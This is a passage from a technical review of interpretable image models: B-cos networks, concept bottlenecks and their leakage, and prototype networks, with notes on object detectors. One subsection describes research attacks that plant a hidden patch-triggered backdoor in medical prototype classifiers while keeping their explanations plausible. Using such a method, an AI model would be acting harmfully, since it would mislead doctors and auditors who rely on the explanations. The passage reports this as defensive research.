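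It is also unclear what a contribution to a coordinate means. If a dog's ear contributes 0.5 to the class score, it is evidence for a dog, but if it contributes 5 pixels to the position of the box's left edge, those pixels are only part of the distance from a zero point. The zero point is the edge of the image in some detectors and the edge of an anchor in others, and changing it would change the contributions even if the prediction stayed the same.

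Many detectors also transform the network's output before they draw the box. CSP, for example, predicts the logarithm of a pedestrian's height. If the head contributes 2.3 and the legs contribute 3.0, the output is their sum, 5.3, and the height is e^5.3, or about 200 pixels. That height is the product of a factor of about 10 from the head and about 20 from the legs, so a reader can't say how many of the 200 pixels are due to the head.

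A network without biases has no simple way to output a typical value, such as the average width of a car, so it has to construct one from the image. Böhle and colleagues saw that some of their classifiers used the edges of the image to add a constant to every class score. A detector might do the same for its boxes, and the map for a car's width would then highlight the edge of the image.

It is still possible to use B-cos layers for such outputs. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) uses them in image generators, which also have to produce exact values. But even post-hoc work often avoids the problem. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) explains each box through its class score alone. It also reports that pixel maps for detectors often just resemble the predicted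 box, so they add little to what the box already shows the user.

### What an exact map leaves out

Böhle and colleagues call their maps faithful because the contributions add up to the score, but removing a pixel doesn't necessarily lower the score by that pixel's contribution. In the example with the weights (1, 0), the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. But if the second input changes from 4 to 0, the input becomes (3, 0), the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second input had lowered the output by widening the angle between the input and the weights, an effect that its contribution of zero doesn't show.

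An exact map can also be hard to read. In the classifiers that used image edges as a constant, every class received large positive contributions from the edges, and the object's features mostly counted against the wrong classes. The maps correctly showed bright edges, but this didn't help explain why the network had recognised a particular object. The researchers changed the training targets so that the network had less reason to push the scores of wrong classes far below zero, and the maps then highlighted the objects. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the way B-cos networks shrink their feature maps left artefacts in the explanations of X-rays. The paper removes these artefacts by shrinking the maps more smoothly.

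Rudin's objection to saliency maps still applies to an exact map, because the map doesn't show what the network detected in the pixels it used. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a basketball photograph that a B-cos network classified as volleyball. The pixel maps for the two classes didn't explain the error.

They solve this by adding a sparse autoencoder, a layer that rewrites the features at each location as a combination of at most 32 concepts from a learned set of 8,192 or 16,384. The rest of the network receives only this rewritten version. Because no layer has biases, the contributions of the concepts add up to the class score, and the contributions of the pixels add up to the strength of each concept. In the basketball photograph, concepts for balls, jerseys, shirts and limbs raised the scores of both sports, which explains the mistake.

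The sparse layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three points compared with the B-cos network alone. In a study, 38 volunteers rated its concepts as much easier to interpret than randomly chosen feature maps of an ordinary B-cos network. The earlier examples of wheel and face units may not be typical of such maps, since Böhle and colleagues had picked them out. However, a small group of the new concepts contributed to every decision rather than to specific ones, and removing them caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

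*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) instead links the features of a B-cos network to training images. Its classifier first guesses a class from the most similar training image. It then selects the features most informative about that class, finds the training images with the closest value for each feature, and takes a majority vote of their labels. A user sees matching regions in the new image and the training images, much as in ProtoPNet. The researchers prove that two images with the same explanation must receive the same prediction, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the first guess, which may not be true for an ambiguous photograph.

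## Concept descriptions attached to detected objects

In *FaCT*, people can name a concept only after training, by looking at images that activate it. Concept bottleneck models make predictions only from attributes that people have chosen and named in advance, such as "black wings". A 2025 system combines this idea with an object detector, so that each detected object gets its own list of named concepts.

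### Predicting attributes before the class

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave one layer of an ordinary classifier one unit per attribute and trained each unit to predict its attribute. This method requires attribute labels only for the training images.

Suppose a small model has three attributes and two species, and computes these scores:

blackbird = 2 × black wings + 1 × yellow beak

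crow = 2 × black wings + 1 × black beak

For a photograph of a blackbird, the model predicts 0.9 for black wings, 0.4 for a yellow beak and 0.6 for a black beak. The scores are 2.2 for blackbird and 2.4 for crow, so the model wrongly predicts crow. A birdwatcher who can see that the beak is yellow sets "yellow beak" to 1 and "black beak" to 0. The blackbird score rises to 2.8 and the crow score falls to 1.8, so the model now predicts blackbird. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention.

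They trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of the already trained first stage. In joint training, both stages learn together, and the loss sums the class and attribute errors. Joint training often gives the best accuracy, but Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, note that it can let the attributes drift from their intended meanings.

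Koh and colleagues tested the models on the CUB bird dataset, which has 200 species and 112 attributes, and on knee X-rays labeled with ten features such as bone spurs. The X-ray models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Wrong species (%) | Typical error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 0.418 |
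| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 0.435 |

The bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network on X-rays and worse on birds, where joint training closed most of the gap. Correcting two of the ten X-ray features lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model whose training had given the features little weight.

### From detected objects to named concepts

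A single list of concepts for a whole image doesn't show whether "black" refers to the dog or the sofa. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a list for each object. The system, OCB, classifies images in four steps:

1. A pretrained model proposes boxes. One version uses Mask R-CNN, which learned COCO's object classes from labelled examples. Another uses Segment Anything (SAM), which outlines objects of any kind. With Mask R-CNN, OCB drops boxes that cover less than 1% or more than 85% of the image or have a confidence below 0.2, and removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression with an IoU threshold of 0.5. It keeps a limited number of the rest, between one and ten in the experiments.
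2. OCB crops out each box and describes both the crops and the whole image in words.
3. It combines these descriptions into one list of numbers.
4. A linear layer turns these numbers into a score for each label. This layer is the only part that needs training.

The words come from SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) built on CLIP. CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors, with similar vectors for images and phrases that match. SpLiCE has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions. It approximates an image's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for a few entries, usually 10 to 30. The weights must be positive because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. A photograph might become 0.3 × "pelican" + 0.2 × "harbor" plus other terms.

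OCB can combine the descriptions in five ways. Suppose a photograph shows two pelicans, and "pelican" has a weight of 0.3 for the whole image and 0.4 and 0.2 for the two crops:

| Method | Numbers for "pelican" |
|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.9 |
| Count | 3 |
| Sum and count | 0.9, 3 |

The count is 3 because it includes the whole image. Concatenation keeps the objects separate, but with seven objects it gives the linear layer 8 × 15,000 = 120,000 inputs.

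The paper warns that the other methods can hide which object a concept came from. With the sum, a user could still trace a concept to its object by checking the separate descriptions. If the linear layer's weight for "pelican" is 2, the contribution of 1.8 consists of 0.6 from the whole image, 0.8 from the first crop and 0.4 from the second. But the linear layer receives only the totals, so a red car beside a blue bus may produce nearly the same input as a blue car beside a red bus.

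### Accuracy with and without objects

The researchers tested OCB on PASCAL VOC and COCO, where an image can have several labels, and on SUN397, a dataset of scenes such as mountains. They also built COCOLogic, which has ten classes defined by rules about which COCO objects appear in an image. "Empty Seat", for example, requires a couch or chair and no person, and "Pair of Pets" requires exactly two of cat, dog and bird. Class sizes range from 24 to 8,252 images.

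The baseline describes only the whole image. A second baseline may use more words per image, about as many as OCB uses in total. The table gives mAP for VOC and COCO and accuracy for the other two datasets. Here mAP measures how well a model ranks images for each label, so the scores don't measure box quality.

| Model | VOC | COCO, broad groups | COCO, single classes | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
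| Whole image | 82.4 | 84.7 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Whole image, more words | 82.9 | 86.3 | 61.7 | 74.9 | 60.0 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 87.3 | 64.1 | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 75.1 | 62.4 |

Adding objects helped on every dataset, and it helped more than adding words. The largest gain over the second baseline was 8.8 points, on COCOLogic with Mask R-CNN. With SAM, the gain on COCOLogic was only 2.4 points. Most of the gain therefore depends on using a detector that has already learned the classes in COCOLogic's rules.

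The scores for Mask R-CNN also come from different settings on different datasets. If OCB combined objects by taking the maximum and used seven objects on every dataset, it would score 65.3 on COCOLogic and 74.0 on SUN397, where the simplest baseline scores higher. Concatenation, which keeps objects separate, scored 0.1 to 2.5 points lower on VOC, COCO and COCOLogic than the method in the table with the same numbers of objects. The loss can be larger with more objects. With ten objects on COCOLogic, concatenation scored 5.2 points lower than the sum.

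The comparison shows that objects make a bottleneck more accurate. It doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by using a bottleneck, because all four models in the table use one.

### A readable stage that starts after the boxes

OCB gets its boxes from an ordinary detector and applies its readable stage afterwards, whereas ProtoP-OD's boxes depend on its unnamed prototypes. Suppose Mask R-CNN misses a person on a couch, and the description of the whole image doesn't mention a person either. OCB outputs "Empty Seat", and its explanation lists a couch and no person. A user can see which omission caused the error, but not why the detector missed the person.

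This arrangement leaves the detector's weights unchanged, so its boxes are exactly as accurate as before, and an engineer can replace the detector with a better one.

The concept descriptions are less reliable than the boxes because they come from CLIP, another opaque network. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* reports that small crops sometimes produce unsuitable concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole and Passerini, 2025) tested bottlenecks that learned their concepts from models like CLIP instead of from experts. On some tasks, the models' labels differed considerably from the experts'. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) warns that concepts learned from these models can be substantially worse than those learned from human labels.

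### How concept scores carry extra information

Leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, can occur even when the true concepts reveal nothing about the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to decide whether a digit was odd or even. The researchers removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always "no". The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

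This was possible because the concept scores reflect how closely each image resembles a 4 or a 5. A 9 that resembles a 4 might score 0.05 for "is a 4", while a 0 might score 0.001. Both scores count as "no", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the digits apart. The researchers had trained the concept stage first, without the odd-or-even labels, so leakage can occur even when the two stages aren't trained together.

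Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this difference, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a lot of information about an image. *VLG-CBM* (2024) cites a related finding that a large random set of concepts was nearly as accurate as a carefully chosen one. High accuracy with SpLiCE's 15,000 entries is therefore weak evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean.

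*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage that swaps the concept stages of two separately trained models. If accuracy drops sharply, each model's second stage had probably adapted to an encoding specific to that model's concept scores.

### Where accuracy on the CUB birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined how much of concept bottleneck models' accuracy on birds comes from the named attributes. CUB is the standard image benchmark for these models. Its usual attribute labels come from Koh and colleagues, who replaced the labels of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species to reduce errors. If most crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even when its wings are out of view. A network can therefore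 predict every attribute correctly by recognising the species first.

The species-level labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks predicted the species-level labels with about 97% accuracy. A model that labeled only what each photograph shows could not reach that accuracy.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original attribute labels, without the photographs. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while common concept bottleneck models exceed 70% accuracy. The researchers treat their figure as a rough reference because each photograph was labelled by a single crowdworker, sometimes incorrectly, and because a network might detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label records.

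To find the source of the additional accuracy, they trained models to predict only the attributes, then fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the resulting scores. They varied how much of the image each score could depend on by changing the backbone. Each feature in a BagNet depends on a small square of the image, here 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, while a feature in ResNet-50 can depend on most or all of the image.

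| Backbone | Attribute accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from attribute scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Limiting each feature to a 33-pixel square of the image lowered species accuracy by 29 points but attribute accuracy by only 5. Much of the species information in ResNet-50's attribute scores therefore seems to come from a wider view of the bird. Some of the drop has other causes, because small squares also hide real attributes such as body shape, and the backbones may differ in other ways. Joint training with the 33-pixel backbone raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered attribute accuracy from 90% to 71%.

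Even with small squares, a score could come from the wrong part of the bird. With species-level labels, scores for head attributes peaked near the head 80% of the time, but those for body attributes peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head instead, since the head is a good indicator of species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

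The researchers also blurred the relevant part of the bird and measured the effect on a concept embedding model, a bottleneck that represents each concept with both a vector and a score. Its concept scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A user who read the scores would not have learned why the prediction changed.

These results weaken claims that readable models lose no accuracy. Koh and colleagues' joint model was only 2.4 points less accurate than an ordinary network on CUB, but it could use information that its attribute names don't express. In the audit, the model whose scores carried about as much information as the attributes was about 30 points less accurate than the unrestricted one. Better attribute labels might narrow that gap. The audit covers only CUB. The X-ray result is less open to this objection, because radiologists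 use the same features to grade arthritis and labelled them for each image.

Researchers could easily calculate a similar reference value for COCOLogic by training OCB's linear layer on COCO's true object labels. They could then check whether OCB scores suspiciously higher with its own concepts.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so Espinosa Zarlenga wants to control leakage instead of removing it. In this view, leakage is benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts leave out about the class, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept.

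Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the predicted class when all concepts are set to their true values. The model then learns to rely on corrected concepts and to use its other units for information the concepts don't provide.

In one experiment with only 22 of the CUB attributes, a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unnamed units and the new loss identified 73.3%, predicted the attributes almost as well, and improved when given simulated human corrections. The two models also used the attributes similarly. For a typical species, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 2.0 when the model with unnamed units was trained without the new loss. Some leaky models trained without that loss hardly benefited from corrections.

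The additional 26 points come from units that a user can't read, so the model's explanations of its predictions are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the other bottleneck lacks the same concepts, so its explanations are incomplete too, and that it is much less accurate. This is a good argument for someone who mainly wants to correct a model's mistakes, but a weaker one for someone who needs to know everything a decision was based on.

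The experiment also used Koh and colleagues' species-level labels, so a simulated correction supplies the typical attributes of the species. These can reveal the species as well as describe the bird. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. Repeating the experiment with labels for individual photographs would show how much of the improvement comes from the attributes a person can see.

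## Tests of whether prototype explanations show what they appear to show

In the audit of concept bottlenecks, a score named after one part of a bird often depended on another part. Prototype maps can mislead in a similar way. When a map highlights a bird's head, a viewer assumes that the network used those pixels and that it responded to the same features a person would notice there. Researchers have tested both assumptions, almost always on image classifiers.

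### Where a prototype responds

ProtoPNet's 7×7 prototype map is enlarged to the size of the image, so in an image 224 pixels wide each cell corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels, about 2% of the image. But a cell can depend on a much larger area, called its receptive field, because every convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring locations. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that in most prototype networks each cell depends on the whole image. Among ProtoPNet's backbones, VGG-19 has the smallest receptive field, which still covers about 70% of the image.

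Enlarging the map also assumes that its cells are arranged like the image's pixels. If the last layer of the backbone swapped the rows and columns of every map, the enlarged maps would point to the wrong places, but ProtoPNet's predictions would stay the same because it uses only the highest score on each map.

Carmichael and colleagues' classifier, PixPNet, takes its features from shallower backbones or earlier layers, where each cell depends on fewer pixels. It also draws its maps differently, using an algorithm that works back through the layers to find exactly which pixels can affect a cell and gives them all that cell's similarity score. Where regions overlap, each pixel keeps the highest score.

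To test the maps, the researchers started from an image of random noise and restored the real pixels in the order of the map's ranking. They recorded how much of the image they had to restore before the prototype's original score returned. Less is better. All results are for uncropped photographs from the CUB bird dataset:

| Backbone | Average receptive field (% of image) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels restored, PixPNet's map (%) | Pixels restored, enlarged map (%) |
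|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, earlier layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-16, last layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, last layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |

PixPNet's maps ranked the important pixels better with every backbone. The researchers say this improvement does not reduce accuracy, and PixPNet's 79.8% is close to the 80.2% they list for ProtoPNet, which had the advantage of cropped photographs. But a version of PixPNet whose cells depend on the whole image reached 81.8%, 6.4 points more than the VGG-13 version in the table. Some of that difference may come from the number of layers, which changes along with the receptive field.

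Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's published code uses accuracy on the test images to guide training, and that its successors' code also lacks separate validation images. The published accuracies of these networks, including those quoted earlier for ProtoPNet, are therefore probably somewhat too high.

The location problem also affects detectors, because it depends on the receptive field's size compared with the object. Detectors use larger photographs, so each cell depends on a smaller share of the image, but the 228-pixel window of Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 is still taller than a 200-pixel pedestrian and almost three times as wide. PixPNet's remedy, small receptive fields, is harder to apply to detectors. A square 70 pixels wide contains enough information to recognise a shoe, but not to estimate the person's height. A detector could compute its prototype maps from small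 receptive fields and its boxes from large ones, but it would then predict the boxes without using the prototypes, as CSPP does with heights.

*ProtoMask* (2025) limits what a prototype can depend on by cutting the image into segments and giving the classifier each segment as a separate view, so pixels outside the segment can't affect the result. *OPAL* (2026) makes prototypes compete at every location and takes each prototype's score from a single cell. It describes the matching image patch as the exact evidence for the score, which is true only if the cell depends on nothing outside that patch.

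### Whether the network's idea of similarity matches a person's

Even a perfectly located patch can be misleading if the network groups patches that people would see as unrelated. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrated this "semantic gap" in *PIP-Net* (2023) with cartoons of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. ProtoPNet's cluster loss only pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes, so a single "happy" prototype that responds to both the sun and the dog satisfies it, although a person would expect a separate prototype for each.

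PIP-Net adds training that doesn't depend on the classes. It makes two versions of each photograph, for example with different colours or cropping, that a person would still regard as showing the same thing. At each location, a softmax divides a total activation of 1 among all prototypes. An alignment loss then compares the activations z′ and z″ of the same patch in the two versions:

Loss = −log(z′ · z″), averaged over all locations

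With two prototypes and activations of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) for two versions of a patch, the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the second version instead activates the other prototype, with (0.1, 0.9), the loss rises to 1.71. Two matching patches at (0.5, 0.5) still have a loss of 0.69, so training also pushes each patch towards a single prototype. One prototype that responded everywhere would make this loss zero, so a second loss requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of training images.

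The classifier takes the highest value on each prototype map, multiplies it by a weight that can't be negative, and adds up the results. Most weights are zero, and a typical bird prediction uses four or five prototypes for the winning class.

To check whether each prototype had a consistent meaning, Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches it matched best and measured what share contained the same labelled body part. This share, called purity, was 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.14 for ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. PIP-Net scored 0.65 with a ResNet-50 backbone and 0.93 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Its accuracy on the birds was 82.0% with ResNet-50 and 84.3% with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, list 84.5% and 88.4% for the ordinary networks, so PIP-Net was less accurate by 2.5 and 4.1 points.

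PIP-Net's high purity depends on more than the alignment loss. Nauta and colleagues also changed the backbones to produce finer maps, with 26×26 or 28×28 cells. When Janusz and colleagues trained PIP-Net with 7×7 maps and most of the backbone frozen, its purity fell to 0.34, below ProtoPNet's. The purity score also covers only the ten best matches, which are the most likely to look alike.

Detectors have the same semantic gap, since class labels don't specify which patches a person would group together. PIP-Net's remedy should be easier to transfer than PixPNet's, because the alignment loss is applied at each location and needs no class labels. ProtoP-OD already has the softmax competition and could add the loss. PIP-Net's last step would have to change, because it records only whether a prototype is present. Nauta and colleagues note that it can't count, and a detector has to output five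 boxes for five pedestrians.

### Manipulated explanations

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) deliberately made two prototype networks show misleading explanations. The first was ProtoViT, a successor of ProtoPNet with a vision transformer backbone. Like ProtoPNet, it replaces its prototypes with patches of training images so that people can look at them. The researchers took a trained bird classifier, replaced each prototype with the closest match from a collection of car photographs, and then retrained the last layer.

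The resulting bird classifier explained its decisions with pictures of cars. It identified one seabird mainly because the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6% with one backbone, from 87.2% to 85.7% with another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest.

A likely reason is that the classifier only needs reference points. A navigator can work out a ship's position from its distances to enough landmarks, whatever they are. Similarly, 2,000 similarity scores can distinguish the birds even if each one measures similarity to part of a car. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. The mismatch is obvious with cars, but the researchers warn that people looking at ordinary bird prototypes may see resemblances that the network doesn't use.

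The second attack planted a backdoor in PIP-Net classifiers for skin lesions and bone X-rays. The researchers added a small patch to a corner of the training images, swapped the labels of those images, and continued training. They used PIP-Net's own alignment loss to keep each patched image's prototype activations close to those of the same image without the patch. In the most successful version, accuracy on skin images without the patch was 87.5% instead of 87.6%, but adding the patch changed 91% of the predictions. Across both tasks and three backbones, the patch changed between 75% and 91% of predictions.

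A doctor using such a classifier would see plausible rectangles on the lesion and none on the patch. In one example, the only visible change was a new prototype in a believable place. Large receptive fields probably help, because they let a patch in the corner affect a cell on the lesion. Looking through all the prototypes wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, since none of the images used to display them contains the patch. In a variant that the researchers call a "red herring", the network displays false but convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

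Baniecki and Biecek also tested the claim that PIP-Net can abstain on unfamiliar images. Nauta and colleagues had reported that a classifier for cats and dogs accepted only 13% of bird photographs as familiar. The medical classifiers that Baniecki and Biecek tested accepted about 65% of bird photographs.

They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable" and deserve no more trust in high-stakes decisions than ordinary networks. They think concept bottlenecks are harder to manipulate because their concepts have labels, but they didn't test this by attacking any.

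The attacks require full access to the network or its training, so they are not evidence that an honestly trained network misleads its users. They show that exact arithmetic from prototypes to classes can't protect against a misleading earlier stage. Baniecki and Biecek did not test detectors, but this limit applies to detectors too. Swapping the displayed patches would not work on CSPP, ProtoP-OD or PIEDet, because none of them ties its prototypes to training patches. A backdoor might be even easier to hide in some detectors. For example, CSPP computes a pedestrian's height without the prototypes, so an attacker could try to shrink the box while leaving the prototype maps unchanged.

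### Studies with people

A prototype's benchmark score may not reflect how useful the prototype is to a person. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) wrote that researchers had not sufficiently explored users' perspective.

The earlier studies were small or compared only a few designs. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) introduced the classifier ProtoPool. In its study, crowdworkers each answered 60 questions about prototypes without knowing which network had produced them. They preferred ProtoPool's prototypes when it subtracted the average similarity in a map from the highest, which penalises prototypes that respond everywhere.

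*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people to guess a class from its prototypes, then to judge whether each prototype was useful for identifying it. The classes were everyday ones, so no knowledge of bird species was needed. The participants judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's completely useful.

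The *DisParQ* study, described earlier, had 120 participants. Each answered 21 questions about whether a prototype always marked the same part and 21 about where its match was in a new image. For the matching questions, the correct answer was the region where the network located the prototype.

Asking participants to find the match is more informative than asking them to rate explanations, because matching has a right answer that they can't infer from how convincing a picture looks. People who only rate explanations may approve of whatever seems plausible. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) cites earlier user studies in which this bias made it hard for people to predict a network's answer. The paper concludes that prototype networks are not yet reliable enough to assist with decisions.

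All these studies used classifiers. Their results probably also apply to what a detector's prototypes mean, since a person would learn that from similar patches. But the studies did not test whether a prototype map helps someone notice a missed pedestrian or a badly placed box.

### A comparison of three prototype networks

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 measures, 13 of them new. The measures fall into five groups:

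- Completeness: whether a prototype's score stays the same when noise covers everything outside the highlighted region.
- Continuity: whether scores stay the same after slight changes to the brightness, colour and sharpness of the whole image.
- Contrast: whether different prototypes respond to different things.
- Complexity: whether prototypes stay on the object and on one part of it.
- Compactness: how many prototypes the network and each prediction use.

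All three networks had a ResNet-50 backbone and 7×7 maps. The datasets included CUB and NICO, a set of animal photographs that the researchers split so that the test and training images had different backgrounds. The paper describes the NICO task as object detection, but the networks classified the images without outputting boxes. A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score.

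| Network | Accuracy, CUB (%) | Active prototypes, CUB | Accuracy, NICO (%) | Active prototypes, NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 1,348 | 90.0 | 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 168 | 89.9 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 68 | 91.4 | 71 |

Schlinge and colleagues rank PIP-Net first for both accuracy and interpretability. It was the most accurate on all four datasets, its prototypes were the most distinct, and noise outside the highlighted region affected them least. Neither ProtoPNet nor ProtoPool was clearly better than the other. ProtoPool did better on NICO and on a task with several labels per image, but it did worse on the birds, where its prototypes often marked the background.

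All three networks scored poorly on whether a prototype keeps to one body part. PIP-Net did slightly better than the others, but far worse than its purity of 0.93 would suggest, partly because the new measure covers the whole test set instead of the ten best matches. Removing ProtoPNet's supposed background prototypes lowered its accuracy on the birds by one point and left its focus on the background about the same.

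The networks' accuracies on birds and cars were 5 to 10 points below the originally published ones, which the researchers attribute mainly to their different training setup and, for PIP-Net, to the coarser maps. They did not include an ordinary ResNet-50, so the comparison does not show how much the prototypes reduce accuracy. Most of the measures would work for a detector if an evaluator applied them to one detected object at a time. Evaluating a detector would also require testing whether the bounding box stays in place when noise covers everything the explanation leaves out.

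### Newer designs that respond to the criticism

*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* addresses prototypes that repeat one another. Its classifier removes the background, groups the remaining patches of each class by similarity, and uses the average of each group as a prototype. The groups must be about equally large so that the prototypes don't all represent the same part.

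To measure repetition, the paper draws a fixed-size box around the peak of each prototype map and calculates distinctiveness as 1 minus the average IoU between pairs of boxes. If two of three prototypes mark the same spot and the third box does not overlap theirs, the average IoU is 1/3 and the distinctiveness is 67%. The table also gives the consistency score from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), which is the share of prototypes that mark the same body part across images. All networks used the same vision transformer backbone and five prototypes per bird species.

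| Network | Consistency (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| ProtoPool | 29.3 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Improved network from the 2022 paper | 67.8 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
| Grouped patches | 66.4 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

Grouping made the prototypes much more distinct without lowering accuracy, but a third of them still respond to more than one part. Both interpretability scores rely on the position of a map's peak. In a vision transformer, every location can use information from the whole image, so the scores don't test whether the peak marks the part of the image that produced it. Grouping would suit a detector, because the training boxes already separate most of the background from the objects.

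In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users decide whether a prototype mixes several concepts and choose how to split it, and the system then updates the prototypes. The researchers tried this with 54 participants on birds, cars and pets.

ProtoQuant is designed to keep prototypes stable. It leaves a pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a "codebook", a list of typical feature vectors, by moving each vector towards the image features closest to it. A new last stage classifies the image by its similarity to these vectors. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it reached 87.6% accuracy on the bird images, 0.8 points below the ordinary network. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it reached 77.9%, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network.

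Janusz and colleagues tested stability by changing parts of the image that should be irrelevant to a prototype. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, and ProtoQuant's only from 87.9% to 86.2%. But ProtoQuant had a newer backbone, which may account for some of the difference. Its purity was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's, so its prototypes are more stable but no clearer in meaning. Its explanations can also be long. Limiting it to ten prototypes per class cut accuracy to 67.2%, although further training brought it back to 86.1%.

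An unchanged backbone would be useful in a detector because an engineer could add the codebook to the class branch without affecting the boxes. The class scores would have readable evidence at each location, provided the new stage kept the full maps instead of only their highest values, but the boxes would be no easier to interpret than before.
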